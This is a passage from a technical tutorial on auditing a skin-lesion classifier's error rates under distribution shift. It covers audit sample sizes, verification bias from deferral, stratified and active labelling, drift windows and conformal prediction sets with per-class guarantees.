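| 0 | 74 |
| 1 | 117 |
| 2 | 156 |
| 3 | 192 |
| 4 | 227 |

The smallest audit is rarely the best choice. If the true risk is 1.4%, as on the source data, a sample of 74 has only a 36% chance of containing no malignant cases, so a safe verdict would usually fail the audit. With 227 labels and up to four malignant cases allowed, it would pass 80% of the time.

The clinic has to choose its row of the table before it starts. If it began with 74 labels and moved down a row whenever the bound was still too high, a verdict with a true risk of exactly 4% would pass 12% of the time instead of 5%. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) avoids this problem with confidence sequences, which are intervals that stay valid however often the clinic checks them. They are wider than the ordinary bound at any single sample size, but the clinic could stop as soon as the answer was clear.

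### Sampling by verdict or from the whole stream

The clinic knows the classifier's verdict on every image before anyone labels it, so it can draw 74 images with the verdict "benign" and label only those. If it drew from all incoming images instead, it would need to label about 150 to get 74 "benign" verdicts and about 620 to get 74 "artefact" ones. In the ten-class problem, the same approach would take about 18,400 labels to get 184 cases of a verdict that the classifier gives only 1% of the time.

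A true-class rate is harder to measure because the clinic cannot select malignant images without first labelling them. To find 74 malignant images, it needs to label about 740 if 10% of its images are malignant, and about 7,400 if 1% are. Han and colleagues simulated a problem with 345 classes that required at least 91 labelled cases in each. They drew 31,395 cases at random, an average of 91 per class, from a stream in which some classes were up to ten times as common as others. On average, 59% of the classes had fewer than 91 cases.

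The clinic can estimate the miss rate with fewer labels by checking a separate sample of images for each verdict. Multiplying the share of each true class in a sample by the share of all images given that verdict yields the joint rates. The miss rate is the joint rate for malignant images called benign, divided by the total rate for malignant images. Sampling from the whole stream is still useful when the clinic also wants its class shares and overall accuracy, because it can read these off the sample without weighting.

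### Errors that deferral hides

Once the clinic defers cases, its reviewers produce labels every day, but only for the cases they receive. In the label-shift calculation, about 84 of the 495 images called benign were borderline and 411 were clear. If the clinic defers the borderline images and accepts the clear ones, its reviewers find 24 malignant cases among the 84 but miss another 16 among the accepted images, which they never see.

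Treating the reviewers' cases as typical of all "benign" verdicts would give a risk of 29%, while assuming that the accepted verdicts were all right would give 4.8%. To get the correct figure, the clinic has to audit some accepted images at random. Say it labels 103 of the 411 and finds 4 malignant ones. Each audited image represents about four accepted ones, so the overall risk is

(24 + 4 × 4) / 495 = 8.1%.

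Pooling the two groups without weights would give 28/187, or 15%. In general, each labelled case should count 1/π times, where π is its probability of receiving a label. Here π is 1 for deferred images and about 0.25 for accepted ones. To decide whether to keep accepting clear images, the clinic should look at that group alone. Its estimated risk is 3.9%, but the upper bound is 8.7%, so 103 labels are too few to justify accepting these images.

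Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical example of 500 people screened for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among the biopsied patients, the scan detects 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. Weighting each group up to its full size lowers this estimate to 57%.

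The corrected figure depends heavily on a few patients. The corrected detection rate would be 77% if the 40 biopsies had found two cancers instead of five, and 87% if they had found one. Cronin and Vickers also examined a published cervical cancer study that reported a corrected detection rate of 100%. That study had found no missed cases, and a single one would have lowered the rate to 70%. A weighted estimate therefore needs an interval, and the audit of accepted cases needs enough labels to contain several errors.

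*Effectiveness of VIA, Pap, and HPV DNA Testing*, a cervical screening study in India, used a planned version of this design. The researchers randomly selected some women with negative results for further examination, then weighted the women with tissue results to represent the full cohort of 2,331. They calculated separate weights for each combination of results on the three tests.

Weighting is valid only if the probability of receiving a label depends only on things the clinic has recorded, such as the verdict and the scores. Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*, compare several corrections that share this assumption. The assumption fails if doctors also request a second look when a patient seems ill, because those patients are then more likely to have cancer than others with the same scores. Every case must also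 have some chance of receiving a label. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) observes that when people always handle a certain kind of case in a way that leaves its outcome unknown, a model can only extrapolate to such cases. A small random audit fixes both problems because the clinic itself sets each case's probability of being labelled.

*From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) describes similar gaps in lending, hiring and content moderation. Deferral can also distort the class mix of the labels. In experiments with an imbalanced dataset, every deferral method tested in *Too Much of the Same* (2026) sent people a larger share of the minority class than of the majority class.

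### Choosing which cases to label

A clinic can get by with fewer labels if it samples more heavily where errors are common, as long as it weights each group's result by the group's size. With 100 random labels from the 495 "benign" verdicts, the standard error of the estimated risk is about 2.7 percentage points. Labelling 32 borderline and 68 clear images instead reduces it to 2.4, and random sampling would take about 132 labels to match that. Even badly calibrated scores can define the groups, provided the groups differ in risk.

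Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, simulated audits of 200 answers from the language model GPT-5.5, which answered 80.5% of a set of exam questions correctly. They grouped the answers by the model's stated confidence. Sampling each group in proportion to its size estimated accuracy with a typical error of 2.46 percentage points, and the best possible allocation gave 2.41. A simple random sample would have an error of about 2.8, so proportional sampling would need roughly a fifth fewer labels for the same error. Taking equal numbers from each group raised the error to 4.56 points because too many labels went to small groups and too few to large ones. The paper also considers using the labels to correct an automated judge, but on idealised assumptions this needed fewer human labels than direct random auditing for only 6 of 56 pairings of a model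 and a judge.

Prediction-powered inference can save labels without changing which cases people see. An earlier section showed that it goes wrong when the labelled cases come from the old class mix, but here both the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the target data. The formula in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) adds up two parts:

λ · (average score of the unlabelled cases) + average of (label − λ · score) over the labelled cases,

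where a label is 1 for a malignant case and 0 otherwise. Suppose that λ is 1, the unlabelled images have an average malignant score of 2.5%, and the 100 audited ones have an average score of 3% and include 9 malignant cases. The estimate is 2.5 + (9 − 3) = 8.5%. The audit happened to draw slightly riskier images than usual, and the scores correct for this even though they are far too low.

The reduction in variance depends on how well the scores predict the labels. With a correlation of 0.5, the best λ cuts the variance by a quarter if there are many unlabelled cases. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for planning how many cases to label, which reduce to the classical ones when the predictions are uninformative.

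Active testing chooses which individual cases to label. The basic method, described in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025), draws each case with a probability proportional to its expected loss. In *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026) combine this method with a correction based on easily obtained predictions. They estimated the average loss of models on four regression and two image datasets, using up to 500 labels and 1,000 repetitions. Their method usually had a lower median error than random sampling, although one version only matched it on one image dataset.

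Ordinary active testing did worse than random sampling on both image datasets, probably because the model used to choose cases predicted their losses badly. If that model predicts a low loss for a case, the case is rarely drawn, and an error there gets a very large weight. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues therefore reserve a small share of the probability for uniform sampling, and *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* gives simple random sampling a 30% share in some experiments. The clinic could apply their method to one kind of confusion by counting only malignant images classified as benign as losses. But the confidence intervals rely on a large-sample approximation, so with only three or four errors the exact binomial bound is safer.

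If the clinic only wants to find its least accurate verdict, it can save far more labels. Ji, Logan and colleagues (2020), in *Active Bayesian Assessment of Black-Box Classifiers*, keep a range of plausible accuracies for each verdict. At each step, their program draws one value from each range, selects a case to be labelled from the verdict with the lowest value, and updates that verdict's range. On ImageNet, it needed labels for 9.3% of the test images to identify the least accurate of 1,000 verdicts, compared with 96.9% for random sampling. On an easy text dataset with 14 classes, it needed more labels than random sampling, 11.6% compared with 8.0%.

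Ji and colleagues also used the classifier's average scores as a starting guess, giving it the weight of only one or two labelled cases. With 200 labels on CIFAR-100, this cut the typical error in the accuracy of each verdict from 30.7 to 15.0 points. The even better results they report for full confusion matrices are hard to believe. When cases are chosen for labelling at random and there is no starting guess, the reported error falls 71-fold as the number of labels doubles from 500 to 1,000, whereas sampling error would fall only about 1.4-fold.

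### A rate that keeps changing

An audit describes the period when the clinic collected the cases. If the rate keeps moving, a long window mixes old and new rates, while a short one contains too few errors. Suppose that the clinic audits 50 "benign" verdicts a week and that the risk has risen by 0.25 percentage points a week to 5% now. The last column combines the chance variation with the lag behind the current rate:

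| Window | Expected malignant cases | Expected estimate | Standard error, points | Typical error, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 2.5 | 5.0% | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 4 weeks | 9 | 4.6% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 7 weeks | 15 | 4.3% | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 16 weeks | 25 | 3.1% | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Seven weeks is the best window here. The 16-week window looks the most precise but is the most dangerous, because its estimate is below the threshold while the current risk is above it. Its 800 labels include 25 malignant cases, which gives an upper bound of about 4.3%, and even that is below the true rate. The binomial formula assumes a constant rate, so it doesn't account for drift.

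*Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2024) shows that if the change per period never exceeds a fixed limit Δ, the best window length is proportional to Δ^(−2/3) and the error is proportional to Δ^(1/3). If Δ becomes eight times as large, the window should be a quarter as long, and the error doubles. The clinic seldom knows Δ, so the paper's algorithm compares each window with the shorter ones inside it and treats differences larger than chance would explain as a sign of drift. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (2023) also chooses a window without knowing the drift, with a similar guarantee.

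Delayed labels make the lag worse. If biopsy results take eight weeks in the example, the expected estimate from the latest seven-week window is 2.25%, less than half the current risk. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) reports that payment companies commonly wait 120 days or more before evaluating fraud models. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated an alarm that goes off when a classifier's precision falls by more than 5%. The alarm went off soon after the decline began when labels were immediate, but it never went off during the simulation when labels were delayed by months or years, as is realistic for mental-health outcomes.

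The clinic can shorten the delay by paying for fast labels on a few recent cases. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) tracks gradual shifts without labels and selects for labelling the cases that contribute most to its uncertainty. The method is built for gradual shifts, so a clinic using it should keep a small random audit to catch sudden ones.

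### Mistakes in the audit labels

The bounds so far assume that every audit label is correct. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) states the same assumption for its own bounds. If the auditors miss a share h of the malignant cases, the clinic has to divide its upper bound by 1 − h. With h = 0.2, a sample of 74 with no reported malignant cases shows only that the risk is below 5%. Showing that it is below 4% takes 93 labels, or 186 if h = 0.6.

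False alarms have the opposite effect. If auditors wrongly label 2% of harmless images malignant, a sample of 74 harmless images contains at least one false alarm 78% of the time. The upper bound remains valid but is higher than necessary. The clinic could remove most false alarms at little cost by biopsying the few patients whose images the auditors labelled malignant. These biopsies would not find the cancers the auditors missed, so the clinic also has to recheck a random sample of the images labelled harmless.

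According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, checking positive results with a superior test and negative results with a different one makes a diagnostic method look better than it is. The article describes a study of lung scans for blood clots in which only 57 of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans received the reference test. For the others, the researchers relied on whether signs of a clot appeared later. The clinic should therefore use the same standard to label deferred and accepted images, and hide the classifier's verdict from the people who label them.

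Auditors who see only the images would also miss the 90 hidden cancers in the earlier example and report a risk of 8.1% instead of 26.3%. Patient follow-up could reveal these cases, but those labels may take months to arrive.

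## Prediction sets with a guarantee for each class

An audit measures how often the verdict "benign" is wrong, but it doesn't show which images called benign need a second look. Conformal prediction replaces each image's single verdict with a prediction set, a list of labels that contains the true one with a stated probability, called the coverage. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed the method over several decades, according to the tutorial *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021).

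### From scores to sets

The most common version, split conformal prediction, needs a trained classifier and some labelled cases that it did not see in training. Suppose the clinic wants 80% coverage and has nine such images. The procedure has four steps:

1. For each image, subtract the softmax score of its true class from one. The result is the nonconformity score, which is high when the classifier gave the true class a low score.
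2. Sort the results. Let them be 0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.07, 0.10, 0.15, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.85.
3. With n images and a permitted miss rate α, multiply (1 − α) by (n + 1), round up, and take the nonconformity score at that position as the threshold. Here 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth smallest score, 0.60.
4. For a new image, return every label whose nonconformity score is at most 0.60, which means every label with a softmax score of at least 0.40.

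An image with scores of 0.92 for benign, 0.06 for malignant and 0.02 for artefact gets the set {benign}. One with scores of 0.52, 0.45 and 0.03 gets {benign, malignant}. If the scores are 0.38, 0.33 and 0.29, no label passes and the set is empty.

If the new image comes from the same population as the other nine, the nonconformity score of its true label is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten scores are sorted. It has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight, in which case the set contains the true label. This holds for any classifier, even a badly calibrated one, although a poor classifier will produce larger sets. Nine images are too few for a target of 95%, which would require the tenth smallest of nine scores. The threshold would then be infinite, and every set would contain all three labels.

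### Turning sets into deferrals

The clinic can act on a set with a single label. It should defer {benign, malignant} and {malignant, artefact} to a person, because confusing the labels in either set can lead to a loss of 50 units. The set {benign, artefact} needs no review, because confusing those labels causes no loss in the running example. The clinic should also defer empty sets.

A simpler rule defers every set with more than one label. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that such sets may require human intervention, and adjusts conformal prediction to produce more single-label sets. Without such an adjustment, the rule can send many cases to humans. In *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams* (2022), a CIFAR-100 classifier with about 65% accuracy produced sets of more than 15 labels for 20% of the images.

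Coverage does not limit the error rate among single-label sets. At 95% coverage, the sets for 1,000 source images can miss the true label 50 times. If all 50 misses are malignant images with the set {benign}, and 700 images have that set, then 7.1% of those 700 are malignant, well above the 4% deferral threshold. *Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) cites an analysis of drug-discovery data in which more than 30% of the {active} sets were wrong, although the permitted miss rate was 1%.

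Jin and Ren correct the sets of the selected cases by recalibrating them using only labelled cases that the same rule would have selected. *Selecting informative conformal prediction sets with false coverage rate control* (2024) instead limits the expected share of wrong sets among those selected. *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams* defers cases first and then calibrates on the cases that remain. All three methods need labelled cases that resemble the new ones, so labels from the source data may not be enough after a shift.

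### One threshold per class

The basic method guarantees average coverage, P(y ∈ C(x)) ≥ 1 − α, where C(x) is the set for input x. Coverage for each class is a stronger requirement:

P(y ∈ C(x) | y=j) ≥ 1 − α for every class j.

Average coverage weights each class by its share of the images. In the example with 50 misses, average coverage was 95% even though only half of the malignant images had "malignant" in their prediction sets.

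The Mondrian method guarantees coverage for each class by running the procedure separately on each one. Suppose the threshold calculated from malignant images alone is 0.88. The prediction set then includes "malignant" whenever its softmax score is at least 0.12. An image with scores of 0.80 for benign, 0.15 for malignant and 0.05 for artefact gets {benign} under the shared threshold of 0.60. With separate thresholds of 0.30 for benign and 0.88 for malignant, the same image gets {benign, malignant} and goes to a person.

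These thresholds remain valid under label shift because the distribution of inputs within each class, and therefore of their nonconformity scores, doesn't change. The clinic doesn't need to estimate its new class shares. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, caution that the sets become larger when classes overlap and that each class needs its own calibration cases. A finite threshold requires at least 9 cases per class for 90% coverage and 19 for 95%.

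Han and colleagues tested the method on simulated label shifts with 10 and 60 classes. At a 90% target, coverage for the worst class was 88.7% to 89.2%. When they weighted the data as if the shift were a covariate shift, coverage for the worst class was only 79.9% to 86.5%.

A guarantee for each class still limits only a true-class rate, while the clinic's decision depends on a predicted-class rate. Suppose that 95% of malignant images have "malignant" in their sets, and that 75% of the other images have sets without it. Of 1,000 source images, 680 then have sets without "malignant", and 5 of those 680 (0.7%) are malignant. At the referral clinic, the guarantee still holds but a larger share of images is malignant, so 470 of 1,000 images have sets without "malignant" and 20 of those 470 (4.3%) are malignant, which is slightly above the deferral threshold.

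Podkopaev and Ramdas allow a different target for each class, so the clinic could set a 97% target for malignant images. If 65% of the other images then have sets without "malignant", the risk falls to 12 in 402, or 3.0%. The clinic does need its class shares to choose this target, but it can estimate them from the verdicts if label shift holds.

### Weighted thresholds

If average coverage is enough, the clinic can keep one procedure for all classes and weight the labelled source cases to resemble the target data. Under label shift, each case's weight is its class's share of the target data divided by that class's share of the source data. Podkopaev and Ramdas tested this in a simulation in which the shares of three classes changed from 10%, 60% and 30% to 30%, 20% and 50%. Unweighted sets fell short of the intended 90% coverage, while weighted sets reached it, even with ratios estimated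 by BBSE. The exact guarantee requires the true ratios. With estimated ratios, the guarantee holds only as the amount of data approaches infinity.

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) uses the importance weights described earlier to account for covariate shift. Suppose the two calibration images with the highest nonconformity scores, 0.60 and 0.85, are blurred and the other seven are sharp. As in the earlier example, each blurred image has a weight of 2.5 and each sharp image has a weight of 0.625.

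For a new sharp image, the ten weights add up to 10: 4.375 for the seven sharp calibration images, 5 for the two blurred ones and 0.625 for the new image itself. The threshold is the lowest score for which the calibration images at or below it have at least 80% of the total weight, which is 8 here. The images scoring up to 0.60 have a combined weight of 6.875, and those scoring up to 0.85 have 9.375, so the threshold rises from 0.60 to 0.85. The set now includes any label with a softmax score of at least 0.15. For a new blurred image, the total weight is 11.875, and 80% of that is 9.5. The nine calibration images have a combined weight of only 9.375, so the set contains all three labels.

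Like other methods that use importance weights, this one requires covariate shift and target inputs within the range of the source inputs, as *JAWS* (2022) states. It also requires weights that are known or well approximated, as *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) stresses. The 2019 paper obtained correct coverage with estimated weights, but on an example with far fewer input variables than an image has. The guarantee is for average coverage over many repetitions, as *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) notes. Han and colleagues point out that combining the weights with a separate threshold for each class can provide coverage for each class under covariate shift.

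### Guarding against an unlucky calibration sample

The 80% coverage in the first example is an average over all the samples of nine images that the clinic might have drawn. For any one sample, there is a 20% chance that the coverage is below 70%. A PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee limits this risk by ensuring that the coverage is at least 1 − α with a probability of at least 1 − δ over the calibration data.

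*PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (Si, Park and colleagues, 2023) provides such a guarantee for average coverage. The method calculates an exact binomial interval for each joint rate in the source confusion matrix and for each verdict share in the target data, which makes 12 intervals with three classes. It then solves the label-shift equations using these intervals instead of single numbers, which gives a range for each class ratio. Finally, it chooses a threshold that is safe for any ratios within these ranges.

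The method makes the same assumptions as BBSE, including pure label shift. The classifier must also be accurate enough on every class for the calculation with intervals to work.

Si and colleagues tested the method on five datasets, with 100 repetitions each. In one test, one chest X-ray finding rose from 4.5% to 44.5% of cases. The method met its guarantee in every experiment, but a version that treated the estimated ratios as exact did not. The method's prediction sets were smaller than those of the only baseline with a valid guarantee, except when the shift was small and calibration data were limited. The shifts came from resampling by class, so the tests do not show how the method performs when the label shift assumption fails.

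### Source thresholds on real shifts

Han and colleagues also tested source thresholds on shifts that need not keep each class the same. The table shows the results at a 90% target, with one shared threshold before the arrow and one threshold per class after it:

| Shift | Classes | Average coverage | Worst class | Labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 photographs, noise added | 100 | 83.8% → 82.4% | 38.7% → 66.9% | 2.6 → 3.6 |
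| Clip art to photographs | 65 | 98.1% → 97.4% | 19.2% → 86.4% | 1.6 → 3.3 |
| Sketches to photographs | 345 | 97.2% → 94.5% | 45.6% → 61.7% | 4.9 → 13.9 |
| Human actions, different sensor | 5 | 50.1% → 49.4% | 0.0% → 0.1% | 0.72 → 0.75 |

With the shift from clip art to photographs, the shared threshold's average coverage was well above the target, but the sets for one class missed the true label four times in five. Using separate thresholds for each class mostly fixed this. With the shift from sketches, separate thresholds helped the worst class, but the average coverage of the weakest tenth of classes fell from 86.9% to 78.0%, and the sets almost tripled in size.

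After the change of sensor, class thresholds made almost no difference. The sets contained fewer than one label on average, so at least a quarter of them were empty. Deferring empty sets would catch some of these failures but would miss sets with one wrong label. Han and colleagues note that the source thresholds alone aren't enough to predict which of these outcomes will occur.

### The cost of coverage without target labels

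Without target labels, no method can avoid this problem under every joint shift, for the reason given earlier. Han and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much larger the sets must become for such a method to still cover every class.

Suppose that 1,000 new images include 100 that are clearly malignant and 100 that have an unfamiliar shadow and get low malignant scores from the classifier. Either none of the shadowed images is malignant or all of them are. If all are, there are 200 malignant images, and 90% coverage allows 20 misses. The method must therefore put "malignant" in the sets of at least 80 shadowed images. It can't tell the two cases apart, so it does the same when the shadows are harmless, and the clinic reviews at least 80 images unnecessarily.

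In general, let m be the share of all images that have a shadow, and θ the share of malignant images that have one if all the shadowed images are malignant. The number of unnecessary labels per image is at least

m(θ − α)/θ.

In the example, this is 0.1 × 0.4/0.5 = 0.08. Randomizing the method does not help. Always returning every label would satisfy the guarantee, so the theorem rules out only sets that are both reliable and as small as possible in each case. Assuming label shift or covariate shift can exclude one of the two cases, which is how the earlier methods avoid this trade-off.

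### Setting the thresholds with a labelled audit

With labelled target cases, Han and colleagues' audit sets a threshold for each of K classes as follows:

1. Collect m labelled target cases of a class and sort their nonconformity scores.
2. Find the smallest k for which a binomial count with m trials and success probability 1 − α reaches k with a probability of at most δ/(2K).
3. Use the k-th smallest score as the threshold for that class. If no k up to m qualifies, use an infinite threshold, so that the label enters every set.
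4. Repeat for the other classes.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every class then has coverage of at least 1 − α. A finite threshold requires (1 − α)ᵐ to be at most δ/(2K). At 90% coverage and δ = 0.05, this takes 46 labels per class for three classes and 74 per class for 60 classes. If the clinic wants 97% coverage for malignant images and no guarantee for the others, it needs 122 labelled malignant images and would have to label about 305 random images to find them.

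A finite threshold can still produce prediction sets too large to be useful. Han and colleagues tested the audit on recordings of 60 human actions, with different people in the source and target data. With 79 labels per class, the audit's sets were 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary class thresholds calibrated on target labels, which have no joint guarantee. With so few labels, the audit has to use the highest of the 79 scores in each class, while the ordinary method uses the 72nd lowest. The ratio fell to 2.9 with 99 labels per class and to 2.25 with 149.

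The ordinary method also needs a fair number of labels. With 19 target labels per class, its average coverage over the weakest tenth of classes was 75.7%, below the 79.3% from source thresholds. It overtook them at about 42 labels. A clinic with only a few target labels might do better keeping its source thresholds if the shift is as mild as this one.

To make the sets nearly as small as the scores allow, each threshold must be close to the lowest valid one. If every threshold should lie within ε of that value, the total number of labels grows in proportion to

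K · ε⁻² · log K.

Halving ε therefore quadruples the number of labels needed. The factor log K arises because all the thresholds must be right at once. Going from 10 to 100 classes takes about 20 times as many labels in total, or twice as many per class. Han and colleagues prove that no procedure with a fixed number of labels per class can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. The upper bound assumes that cases of each class are not too sparse near the threshold. In their simulations, the number of labels needed for a 90% success rate was between 0.84 and 2.22 times the theoretical scale, with one of 72 settings unresolved. The formula is therefore better for comparing audits than for planning the exact size of one.

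### Predicting where the classifier fails

An audit can also help identify which inputs the classifier gets wrong. Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, split the labelled target cases into two parts. They train an audit model on one part to predict the probability that the fixed classifier labels an input correctly, and use the other part to calibrate the prediction sets.

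With two classes, the audit model's output directly gives new class probabilities. If the classifier calls an image malignant and the audit model estimates a 0.7 chance that this is right, the new probabilities are 0.7 for malignant and 0.3 for not malignant. Ordinary conformal prediction with these probabilities guarantees average coverage under any shift, because the calibration cases come from the target data. In another version, Zhou and colleagues group the inputs by the predicted reliability of the classifier's labels and guarantee coverage within each group.

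Zhou and colleagues tested both versions on tissue images that may contain tumours. Of the target images, 90% came from the hospital that had supplied the training data and 10% from another. With 200 to 2,000 labelled target images, all the methods reached 90% average coverage. Ordinary conformal prediction too often missed the true label on images where the classifier was unreliable, and retraining the classifier produced unnecessarily large sets. Using the audit model improved coverage on the images where the classifier was unreliable, with sets about as small as those of the ordinary method. They say the main limitation is that the method depends on the quality of the audit model, which is hard to train well when labels are few and some must be kept for calibration.

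Their method does not need a minimum number of labels for every class, which is a large advantage when there are many classes. But neither version guarantees coverage for each true class. Suppose the audit model marks 100 images as unreliable and 20 of them are malignant. At 90% coverage within this group, the sets can miss the true label for ten images, and all ten could be malignant.

A clinic with enough labels could use the audit model to produce better scores and Han and colleagues' procedure to set a threshold for each class. The guarantee would hold if the clinic trained the audit model and set the thresholds on separate cases. If the audit model recognised the unfamiliar cases, the sets should be smaller than with the original scores, but neither paper tests this.
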